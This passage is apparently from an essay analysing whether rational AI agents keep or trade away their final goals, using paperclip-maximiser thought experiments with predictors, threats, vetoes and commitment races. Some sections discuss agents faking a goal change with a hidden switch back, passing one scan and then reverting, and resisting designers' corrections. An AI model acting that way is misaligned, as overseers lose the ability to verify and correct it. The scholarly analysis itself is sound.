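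An agent can deceive others even when they can read its code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models played games where they could read each other's programs, and they both cooperated and deceived each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the people who deploy an AI agent can easily create or destroy it. Even proof of what an agent wants today may therefore be of little use, since those people could replace it tomorrow.

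A hidden virus is also a danger to the agent's new goal. Late in the story, the AI becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It realises that its past self would have liked to fake the change, and that a hidden switch back to its old goal would have been almost as good. It remembers not being intelligent enough to build one, but those memories could be false, so it uses a lot of computing power to search itself for the switch. It even considers destroying itself to stop the paperclip maximiser from coming back, but decides the risk is too small to justify that.

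The search helps the agent's partners, who want to find any switch as much as the changed agent does, but it uses up resources. Suppose the agent had agreed to divide its wire equally between paperclips and staples, which would give it 500 paperclips. If it uses a fifth of its resources for the search, it makes only 400. An agent that foresees this loss has less to gain from changing its goal, and any doubts its partners still have reduce the gain further.

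### A series of acceptable changes

Even an honest and permanent change can end badly if other changes follow it. Miller and colleagues continue the case of the paperclip maximiser and the thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each giving equal weight to both goods. The two then unexpectedly meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt the same goal. The numbers below are invented, but they fit the story:

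| What happens | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the original goal | Value by the shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paperclip maximiser never joins the alliance | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| The alliance meets nobody | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| The alliance fights the third AI | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| The alliance gives in | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The paperclip maximiser agrees to join the alliance because that serves its original goal, and then agrees to give in because that serves the shared goal. After these two changes, it works to rid the universe of paperclips, which is the worst possible failure by its original goal.

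*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Alexander, 2012) describes a slower decline. Gandhi refuses to take a pill that would make him a murderer, even for $1 million. If someone instead offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder, he accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and the money could save lives. He then gets the same offer again and again.

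The original Gandhi might be willing to go down to 95%, but no further, because below that he couldn't be sure of keeping to his pacifist ideals. But after five pills, the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take a sixth. He cares a little less about pacifism, and going down to 90% doesn't seem so bad to him. If each successive Gandhi is comfortable with a drop of five percentage points, Gandhi will have taken 100 pills and received $100 million by the time he has no reluctance left.

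Refusing even the first pill would be odd, because it is nearly free money. Alexander's solution is a fence, an arbitrary stopping point that the original Gandhi commits himself to. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth. After five pills, the 95% Gandhi will want to move the fence to 90%, so the possessions have to be things he would still hate to lose.

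Each Gandhi in this story wrongly expects to stop after five more pills. If they could all predict one another, the decline would stop early without any fence. A Gandhi at 5% or below will go all the way to zero. One at 6% refuses the next pill because he can see that it would lead to zero, which is more than five points down. Those from 7% to 11% will therefore stop at 6%, so one at 12% refuses too, and the pattern repeats every six points up to 96%. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills, collects $4 million and stops. He needs the oath only if he wants to take the fifth pill safely.

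This reasoning requires him to know what each later self will tolerate and where the series of offers ends. The paperclip maximiser couldn't have reasoned this way because it did not expect to meet the third AI.

### A veto for every earlier goal

Miller and colleagues propose a safeguard that doesn't require the agent to foresee later offers. Whenever the agent changes its goal, it also gives itself an enormous dislike of any further change that would be worse by any goal it has ever had, which in effect rules such changes out.

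The veto works in both cases. When the third AI threatens war, giving in would leave no paperclips and fighting would leave 400, so the agent fights. Gandhi takes five pills and refuses the sixth, because the original Gandhi would not have accepted a drop to 94%. The veto doesn't help if refusing is just as bad by the original goal. If the war would have destroyed every paperclip, for example, the agent could give in without breaking the rule.

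The veto makes the agent a less attractive ally. Suppose the veto protects only paperclips, and the alliance meets another AI that loves paperclips and hates thumbtacks. This AI makes the same threat in reverse. Giving in would now bring 4,000 paperclips and no thumbtacks, a gain by both the original goal and the shared one, so the former paperclip maximiser would give in and start to hate thumbtacks. Its partner, which gave up half of its own goal for the alliance, can foresee this from the start. Miller and colleagues say that a thumbtack maximiser won't necessarily trust a partner that could easily lose its fondness for thumbtacks in the next change.

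The partner could ask for a second veto to protect thumbtacks. But an agent that wants only paperclips would want its future self to be free to make any change that produces more of them. Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent may therefore limit its future self's ability to add further vetoes, and a partner that noticed this would trust it less. If the agent does accept both vetoes, it will fight both AIs, even though giving in to either would have been worth five times as much by the shared goal.

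A veto could also make the agent lose Omega's prize. An agent that dislikes any change that would reduce the number of paperclips still cares about paperclips to some extent. If Omega rewards only agents that want nothing but staples, this one should fail the scan.

If the third AI had known about the veto before it made its threat, it might have left the alliance alone, since it too would lose something in a war. This is the usual argument for being an agent that refuses to give in.

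### Threats against a goal

Miller and colleagues use the example of a villain with a neuroscanner to show that changing one's goal can be rational. The villain makes a threat rather than an offer. Suppose the paperclip maximiser already owns 10,000 paperclips and can make 1,000 more. The villain will melt the 10,000 unless his scanner, which never makes a mistake, shows at noon that the agent wants staples. If the agent gives in, it makes no more paperclips, but the 10,000 survive. If it refuses, it will have only the 1,000 it can still make. CDT and EDT agents both give in if this is the only threat they will ever face.

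The calculation changes if giving in invites more threats. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters enough, because giving in would bring many more threats. Suppose an agent loses 1,000 paperclips each time it gives in and 10,000 if it refuses, but refusing once would deter everyone else. If giving in would bring ten more threats, the agent would lose 11,000 paperclips by giving in every time, so even a CDT agent refuses. It gives in if nobody else will find out, or if there is nobody else to make a threat.

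An agent that has given up its whole goal has none of it left to surrender, so repeated threats matter less than they do when villains demand money. They matter more if each villain demands only part of the goal. They also matter if the agent has copies or allies that still share its old goal, and villains now expect them to give in too.

Some threats require neither a scanner nor much power. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger tells the paperclip maximiser that he controls the universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him a small amount of resources. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can destroy ten thousand trillion paperclips, its expected loss is 10,000 paperclips, so it should give him anything worth less than that. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might protect itself by visibly changing its utility function, for example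 so that it enjoys taking revenge on such people or no longer cares about the improbable disasters they threaten.

### Refusal as a policy

Suppose now that the villain predicts what the agent will do, and threatens it only if he expects it to give in. He always recognises an agent that would give in, but he mistakes a refuser for one with probability e. An agent with a policy of giving in always ends up with 10,000 paperclips. An agent with a policy of refusing keeps all 11,000 unless he makes a mistake, in which case it loses 10,000 of them. It can expect:

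11,000 − 10,000e

Refusing is the better policy if the villain is wrong about refusers less than 10% of the time. It is worth 10,900 paperclips if he is wrong 1% of the time and 9,500 if he is wrong 15% of the time.

As with Omega's offers, a CDT agent would bind itself in advance to follow this policy, but if it hasn't bound itself by the time the threat arrives, it gives in. An FDT agent refuses even then, provided that the villain modelled its choice and e is below 10%.

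Schwarz calls this advice insane. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. She knows she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage anyone else. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz doesn't see how this is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed, since she can no longer avoid the threat. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

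*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a defence of a modified FDT, compares such cases to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, he has wasted his work and attracted the police, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company that would refuse is therefore almost always safe, but it loses its data if he wrongly expects it to pay. The post treats this loss as the downside of a good policy, much as Demski did with the bomb, but expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle whether to judge the policy or the rare bad outcome.

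Refusing works only if threatening a refuser leaves the villain worse off and he acts on his prediction. A villain who enjoys melting paperclips, or who threatens everyone he meets, won't be deterred. In a discussion of *Quantum suicide, decision theory and the multiverse*, one reader argues that an agent should refuse only if the threat depended on whether the agent would give in. If e is 1%, and the agent thinks more than about 9% of villains threaten everybody, giving in becomes the better policy for an FDT agent too.

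### Racing to commit

A villain can also bind himself to carry out his threat whatever happens. If the agent learns of this before it has committed to anything, refusing may no longer help. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) studies games in which players can make unbreakable commitments. A player can answer a threat with its own threat if it commits first. A player that commits last has in effect kept its threat secret until the others have moved.

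Each side therefore wants to commit before the other does, and may do so before it has thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early on to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but that define bullying slightly differently. One judges whether a demand is fair by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both standard formulas for dividing a gain.

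Suppose the two must divide 100 units of wire, and the second AI can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two shares, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If each AI has committed itself to the formula that favours it, the first insists on 67 and the second on 50, and they go to war, each believing that it is resisting a bully.

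Kokotajlo was not sure this would be a big problem. He says he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit himself to anything. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that updateless agents can avoid commitments that overlook basic contingencies, but still have an incentive to make their decisions depend less on what others decide, so their demands can still conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), warns that credible commitments could let AIs lock in incompatible demands, although the same ability would help them cooperate.

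Revealing its goals has a similar disadvantage for an agent. It lets partners check those goals, but it also shows villains what the agent would hate to lose. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites a result that the ability to simulate each other can let agents cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible. Surrogate goals, described in the previous section, are one way to limit the harm.

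### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent with a policy of refusing threats still wants to accept good offers, so it has to tell them apart. It can't do so just by comparing what it gets if it changes its goal with what it gets if it doesn't. Suppose that Omega's scan is perfect, like the villain's:

| | Paperclips if the agent changes | Paperclips if it keeps its goal | Paperclips if nobody had approached it |
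|---|---|---|---|
| Omega offers to make 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The villain threatens to melt 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

The agent's two options are worth the same in both cases. Only the last column differs, and it describes an outcome that didn't happen, which *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* calls the default. In blackmail, both of the victim's options are worse than the default, whereas in ordinary bargaining the default is worse than the options. But once someone has made a threat or an offer, the default is no longer possible, and the agent may have no way to work out what it would have been.

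One test of whether a proposal is a threat or an offer is to ask what the other party would have done if it had thought the agent ignored incentives. Omega would have made no paperclips, and the villain would have had no reason to melt any. But the villain could get around this test by changing his own goal so that he liked melting paperclips for its own sake. He would then melt them by default, and his demand would look like an offer to stop in return for a favour. To guard against this, the agent would have to ask why he changed his goal. If he did so because he expected agents like this one to give in, the agent should treat the demand as a threat.

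Without a reliable way to find the default, an agent with a policy of refusal can go wrong in two ways. It can mistake Omega for a villain and refuse, losing 9,000 paperclips, or it can mistake a villain for Omega and give in, which may encourage others to try the same thing.

### Predictors that reward opposite goals

An agent that changes its goal to get a reward from one predictor may lose a reward from another. Suppose that Omega will give the agent 10,000 paperclips if it wants staples at noon, and that a rival predictor will give it 10,000 if it still wants only paperclips. Both use scans that are 99% accurate. If the agent changes its goal, it can expect 9,900 paperclips from Omega and 100 from the rival. If it keeps its goal, it can expect 100 from Omega, 9,900 from the rival and 1,000 from its own factory. The expected rewards from the two predictors total 10,000 either way, so the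 agent does better by 1,000 if it keeps its goal.

The agent may not know which predictor it will meet. Let p be the probability that Omega examines it and r the probability that the rival does. Changing is then better if:

0.98 × 10,000 × (p − r) > 1,000

So p has to exceed r by more than about 10 percentage points. An agent that has heard from Omega and has no evidence of a rival can reasonably change its goal. An agent that has heard from neither has no reason to think p is larger than r.

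Rewards for following a decision theory could cancel out in the same way. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* describes a demon that pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, but another demon could just as well pay followers of FDT.

Some rival rewards don't cancel Omega's. If Omega scans the agent at noon and the rival scans it at one o'clock, an agent that wanted staples only between the two scans could win both prizes and go back to making paperclips, for an expected total of 20,800. It would need the hidden switch again, or some other reversal it couldn't stop.

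## How far agents can still be expected to keep their goals

The usual claim about goal stability is that rational agents tend not to change their final goals, because in most situations they would achieve less if they did. A stricter version is that a rational agent never knowingly changes its final goals. A single offer that makes it profitable for an agent to change its goals is enough to refute the strict version, but it weakens the usual claim very little.

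*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* clearly states the strict form while discussing the work of the philosopher Totschnig. If an agent cares only about maximising its utility function and can predict that an action would alter that function, it "will never choose that action", because afterwards it would no longer be maximising what it now maximises.

The premise about the future is true of the paperclip maximiser. If it accepts the staples offer, it will stop trying to make paperclips. But it wants paperclips to exist, and with an accurate scan it can expect far more of them if it changes its goal. The strict form assumes that an agent which stops pursuing something will always end up with less of it. One could defend the strict form by supposing that the agent also wants to remain a paperclip maximiser for its own sake, but then it would have a second final goal, and the argument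 was supposed to work for any goal.

The strict form fails even without a predictor. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent called Sia whose only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Each time she pushes it, her goal changes to pushing the right button as often as possible, and pushing that one changes her goal back. If she gets ten pushes, she can push the left button five times by alternating. She could keep her original goal throughout only by never pushing the left button, and then she would achieve nothing.

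Bostrom and Omohundro defended only the claim that agents usually keep their goals, and both listed exceptions. Adding bargains with Omega to those exceptions does not refute this. To judge the claim, we need to know how strong an agent's ordinary reason to keep its goals is, and how often something outweighs that reason.

The usual form also depends on what else the agent wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation, which is supposed to be useful for almost any goal. Most agents may have several goals, and a means that helps with one can get in the way of others. Unless we know an agent's goals and their weights, we can't infer that it will pursue the means. The case for goal preservation has the same gap. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and also wants to please its programmers, who would prefer it to lose interest in paperclips. Keeping that interest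 helps with the first goal and hinders the second, so what the AI will do depends on which matters more to it.

### What the formal proof covers

Everitt and colleagues come closest to proving the strict form. Their theorem concerns realistic agents, which foresee how a modification would change their behaviour and judge the result by the utility function they have now. Let Q₁ be the value of an act, worked out in this way with the agent's original utility function. If the agent starts with the best possible policy, then at every later step:

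Q₁(the act it chooses) = Q₁(the act its original policy would have chosen)

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen well so far, by its original standard. Today it could adopt a new utility function that would lead it to choose badly tomorrow in some circumstances. But it could also perform the same act in the world today and keep its current utility function. That option scores higher by the original standard, so the agent doesn't adopt the new function, and it will choose well tomorrow too.

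Bill Hibbard earlier proved that at least one of an agent's best policies leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of an ignorant agent, which expects to keep acting as it does now however it modifies itself. Such an agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it might damage itself by accident. Their own theorem covers all of a realistic agent's best policies, so it applies however the agent breaks ties.

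The equation constrains only the agent's acts, so the agent's goals can change without violating it. Suppose the paperclip maximiser will never enter a certain cave. It could adopt a utility function that would have it make staples inside the cave, and everything it actually did would still be best for paperclips. So even in this model, an agent can change its goals as long as the change doesn't affect how well it achieves the old ones.

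Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because they measure performance by the same utility function that the agent uses to choose. The theorem is more useful as an account of what an agent must do to keep its goals. It must anticipate the effects of modifying itself and judge them by its current utility function. If designers give such an agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they intend its utility function to improve as it learns more about what they want, it may modify itself to stop learning.

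The theorem does not apply to an agent that is dealing with Omega, because of an assumption that the world never responds to a modification itself. We can see where the proof breaks down by separating the two things the agent might observe after the noon scan:

| What the agent observes | Paperclips if it kept its goal | Paperclips if it changed its goal |
|---|---|---|
| The prize arrives | 11,000 | 10,000 |
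| No prize arrives | 1,000 | 0 |

In each row, the agent has 1,000 more paperclips if it kept its goal. If each observation were equally likely whether or not it kept its goal, keeping it would be better on average. But the scan is 99% accurate, so the agent is far more likely to get the prize if it changed its goal, and changing is better by 8,800 paperclips on average. The proof is a dominance argument, and it fails here for the same reason as the student's argument against studying for his exam.

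Besides offers that depend on goals, the assumption excludes a driver who can tell from the hitchhiker's face whether he will pay. In the model, what an agent observes can depend on its past actions but not on the policy it will follow. Everitt and colleagues also assume that utility functions do not depend on modifications, which excludes agents with final goals about their own goals. The model also allows only the agent to alter its utility function.

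Without the assumption, a realistic agent still changes its goal only if it expects the change to serve its current goal at least as well as not changing would. This is much weaker than the strict form. We can use it to predict how the agent will decide, but not how often it will decide to change.

### Goals drawn at random

Gallow asks how often an agent would keep its desires if we knew nothing about them. He supposes that Sia's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. We then have the same expectation of how much she likes each outcome, and we think she is as likely to exceed that level by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. We also learn nothing about how much she likes one outcome from how much she likes another.

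On these assumptions, Gallow proves that if Sia has to choose once between two acts with different expected consequences, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This is true even if one act would preserve her desires and the other would change them, so any general tendency to preserve desires has to come from the choices she will have later.

He therefore gives Sia two choices in a row. She first decides whether to keep her desires, and then picks prize A or prize B. If she changes her desires, her new ones will make her pick A. Suppose first that she cares only about which prize she gets. If she now prefers B, she has reason to keep her desires, and if she now prefers A, changing them makes no difference to her. So she never has a reason to change them.

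Sia might also care whether her desires change. She then has three outcomes to compare: keeping her desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting A. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of the first two she likes better, and if she changes them, she gets the third. The better of two random draws is more likely than not to beat a third, so Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If all three draws come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

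The tendency grows with the number of later choices. If Sia has nine prizes to pick from, and new desires would lead her to pick one of them, she would keep her present desires nine times out of ten. By the same reasoning, Gallow finds that she is likely to favour acts that leave her more choices later. He finds no similar tendency to protect her own life, acquire resources or make herself cleverer, which are also on Bostrom's list of things that almost any agent would want. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses Bostrom's list only as supporting evidence, notes that even Gallow's sceptical analysis still finds a tendency to preserve desires.

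Gallow thinks the mechanism should carry over to many other decisions, but he doesn't claim that it carries over to most. He has a natural way to spread probabilities over Sia's desires but knows of none for the decisions she might face.

The result also assumes that the outcomes are independent of what Sia wants. A predictor that can read her desires can choose the prize to suit them. Suppose Omega adds an outcome that Sia likes better than all the others and can have only if she changes. She will now change every time. This is why Omega offers a paperclip maximiser paperclips. Gallow's two-thirds is a reasonable guess for changes that arise by chance, but it is not much of a guide to changes proposed by someone who knows her goals.

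### Why a Newcomb problem appears in the argument

Before discussing desire preservation, Gallow describes a game with a predictor. Sia, who wants only paperclips, may give up 90 paperclips or none at the first stage, and 1 or none at the second. Yesterday, a predictor who never makes mistakes gave her 100 paperclips if he predicted that she would give up 1 at the second stage. She finds out what he predicted only if she keeps her 90 paperclips at the first stage.

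Suppose Sia follows EDT. If she knows the prediction at the second stage, she will keep her last paperclip, because she would learn nothing new by giving it up. If she doesn't know, she will give it up, because that would be a sign that she has the 100. Her best plan is to keep the 90 and then give up the 1, which would leave her with 99. But if she expects to abandon that plan once she learns the prediction, she will give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning it. She then gives up 1 more and ends with 9 instead of none. The EDT agent that would pay to cover the glass wall of Omega's warehouse reasons in the same way.

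Decision theorists call an agent that plans around its own later choices "sophisticated". A "resolute" agent instead picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, so a resolute Sia ends up with 99 paperclips. She is less committed than an agent following UDT, though. If she entered the game at the second stage, already knowing the prediction, she would have no earlier plan to keep to and would not give up the paperclip.

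One critic complained in an online discussion that this part of Gallow's argument "gets distracted by a Newcomb-like problem" with no relevance to what agents in general would want. The critic also thought one-off choices were irrelevant, because the whole idea is that agents try to put themselves in a better position for later. In response to the second complaint, Gallow said he had started with easy cases to introduce the main ideas and then extended the results to sequences of choices. He added that he was trying to prove things about every decision Sia could face, rather than about one model.

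The critic is right that the tendency to preserve desires does not depend on the predictor. Gallow uses the game to explain why people disagree about how a rational agent should act in a sequence of choices, and his result holds on either view. A resolute Sia choosing between the prizes has three plans. She keeps her desires in two of them, so if the plans are equally likely, she again keeps them two times out of three.

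But the game is relevant to how often agents would give up their goals. A resolute agent, such as one that reasons as Gauthier recommends, can win the factory offer just by making a plan, while a sophisticated agent has to bind itself or come to want staples. Gallow notes that if Sia can bind her future self, she will behave exactly like a resolute agent. Agents should therefore change their goals most often when they foresee their own later choices but have no other way to control them.

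### Is giving up a goal ever a mistake?

Gallow assumes that a rational agent judges a change by its present desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether rationality requires this. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

They distinguish two kinds of rationality. Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality. Ends-rationality is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The usual argument for goal preservation can rely only on means-rationality, because its supporters think an intelligent agent could have almost any ends.

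The argument is easiest to follow on what philosophers call the wide-scope view of means and ends. Suppose a woman intends to run a marathon and believes that she has to train for it, but doesn't intend to train. Something has gone wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways for her to put it right on this view. She can decide to train, give up the marathon, or stop believing that she needs to train. If giving up the marathon is acceptable, then an agent can escape any charge of neglecting the means to its end by dropping the end. (Critics of the wide-scope view reply that the three ways are not equally rational. Changing the belief just to escape the conflict seems worse than either of the others.)

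A critic of the timing argument tested it with a simplified version of one of its own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall, but she doesn't press it. According to the timing argument, she is never irrational, because she paints while she has the goal and stops only after she has lost it.

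The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it, and she fails to take that means.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive herself of the means she will need to achieve her goal. If Marian threw away her paint on the first day and still wanted a blue wall on the second, she would have made a mistake. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because Marian doesn't fail to achieve a goal she still has if she no longer has the goal of a blue wall by the time the wall stays white.

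The critic answers that means-rationality is about taking the means to one's goals, not about whether one eventually fails. This seems right. A man who wants his niece to have his house after he dies has to write a will now, even though he will no longer want anything by the time she does or doesn't get it. If only failures that happened while he still had the goal counted against him, he would have no instrumental reason to write the will. Southan and colleagues don't have to accept this conclusion, because they limit their exception to cases where the goal itself is the missing means. But their reason for the exception applies equally to the will.

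Another way to resist the timing argument works even if there is no moment at which Marian goes wrong. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Sergio Tenenbaum argues that whether someone is rational over a period does not depend only on whether she is rational at each moment in it. Suppose a man wants to write a book, but each evening he would rather listen to the radio a little longer. No single evening determines whether the book gets written, but if he always listens to the radio, he never writes it. As *Instrumental Rationality and Proceeding Acceptably Over Time* explains, Tenenbaum would count him as irrational even though he did not act irrationally at any particular moment. On this view, we can't infer that Marian is rational just because she is never irrational at any moment. But this doesn't show that she is irrational, because the man wants to write his book throughout, while she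 stops wanting a blue wall.

Much of the disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. Another reader compared two acts that each produce ten paperclips, one of which also turns the agent into a lover of cakes. An agent that cares only about its next ten paperclips can choose either. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible over its whole existence will avoid the second act, because it would make no paperclips afterwards. Several readers thought that Southan and colleagues must have the short-sighted agent in mind. Southan denied this and said a goal is an end that an agent intends to bring about. He suggested that critics would do better to challenge his view of what having a goal involves.

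He agreed that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and can be rational. He denied only that rationality requires it. He did not predict that AIs would abandon their goals, and he allowed that they might keep them for other reasons. So even if the timing argument succeeds, it doesn't change what we should expect from an agent that ranks its options by its present goal, such as the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues. It matters more when we know only that an agent is rational, because we could no longer infer that it will protect its goals.

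The argument also has a strange consequence for bargains with predictors. If abandoning a goal were never a failure of means-rationality, Gandhi could take the pill that makes him want to kill, and the paperclip maximiser could come to want staples, without either being offered anything in return. The size of the reward would not affect whether the change was permissible.

If the critic is right, the reward does matter. In the original case, Marian has to keep her goal because nobody else will paint the wall. Suppose a decorator who can tell what she wants promises to paint it blue if she stops caring about it. Letting her goal lapse would then be a means to a blue wall, and perhaps a necessary one if she is too slow or clumsy to finish the job herself. The principle that makes it irrational to let the goal lapse in the original case would make it rational here.

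### Intelligence and final goals

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent could combine almost any degree of intelligence with almost any ultimate aim. Miller and colleagues distinguish a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that such combinations are possible, so there could be a brilliant agent that wants only paperclips. The strong form is, roughly, that nothing about being intelligent favours some goals over others.

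Miller and colleagues argue that profitable changes of goal conflict with the strong form. An AI has to be intelligent to see that others would treat it better if it wanted something else, and to rewrite itself so that they can verify the change. If intelligent AIs often do this, an AI's intelligence is evidence about what it is likely to want. The weak form still holds, because the AI wanted only paperclips before it changed, and it might have kept wanting them if nobody had been able to see its goals.

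More intelligent AIs need not be more likely to change their goals, however. An AI clever enough to fake a change can keep its goal, and a much cleverer one might not need anyone's trust. Intelligence would still affect what AIs want, but AIs of intermediate intelligence would be the most likely to change.

How much this matters depends on an AI's environment. Miller and colleagues consider three environments, ranging from dominance by a single AI to intense competition. A dominant AI has little reason to change its goal. An AI that has to deal with others but can survive without pleasing them may gain by changing part of its goal. Under intense competition, they think AIs might converge on nearly the same utility function, the one that does most to get other agents to treat them well.

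The differences are easier to see with some numbers. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser will meet 100 other agents. Each one that can read its goals will make 50 paperclips for it if it wants staples, and the rest will ignore the change. If a fraction f of them can read goals, changing brings 5,000f paperclips. The agent gives up V, the number it would have made if it had kept its goal, so changing pays when:

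f > V/5,000

| Environment | V | Share of agents that must be able to read goals |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant agent | 1,000,000 | No share is enough |
| Some dealings with others | 1,000 | More than 20% |
| Intense competition | 10 | More than 0.2% |

A dominant agent would keep its goal even if everyone it met could read its mind. Under intense competition, V is small because an agent that nobody trusts or helps will soon lose its wire and factory to others, so changing its goal is worthwhile even if only a few others can read it. The usual form of goal preservation is therefore most likely in an agent with no equals and least likely in one among many competitors that can inspect each other.

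Even under intense competition, agents would eventually stop changing their goals. Once an agent has the goal that others reward, it has the usual reason to keep that goal, and it would also risk losing their help if it changed again. Agents would then guard their goals closely, but those goals would not be the ones they started with.

The share in the table should include only agents that insist on the goal itself, since a binding promise may be enough for the others. This could make a large difference in the middle environment. Suppose 30 of the 100 agents can read goals, but 20 of them would accept a binding promise. Only the other 10 would insist on a real love of staples, which is half the number needed to justify the change.

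Agents that reward the old goal weaken the case for changing it, as Omega's rival did. In the middle environment, the change is worthwhile only if there are over 20 more agents that reward a love of staples than agents that give the same reward for the old goal. If 30 agents reward a love of staples and 15 reward the old goal, the paperclip maximiser should keep its goal, even though almost a third of the agents it meets would reward it for changing.
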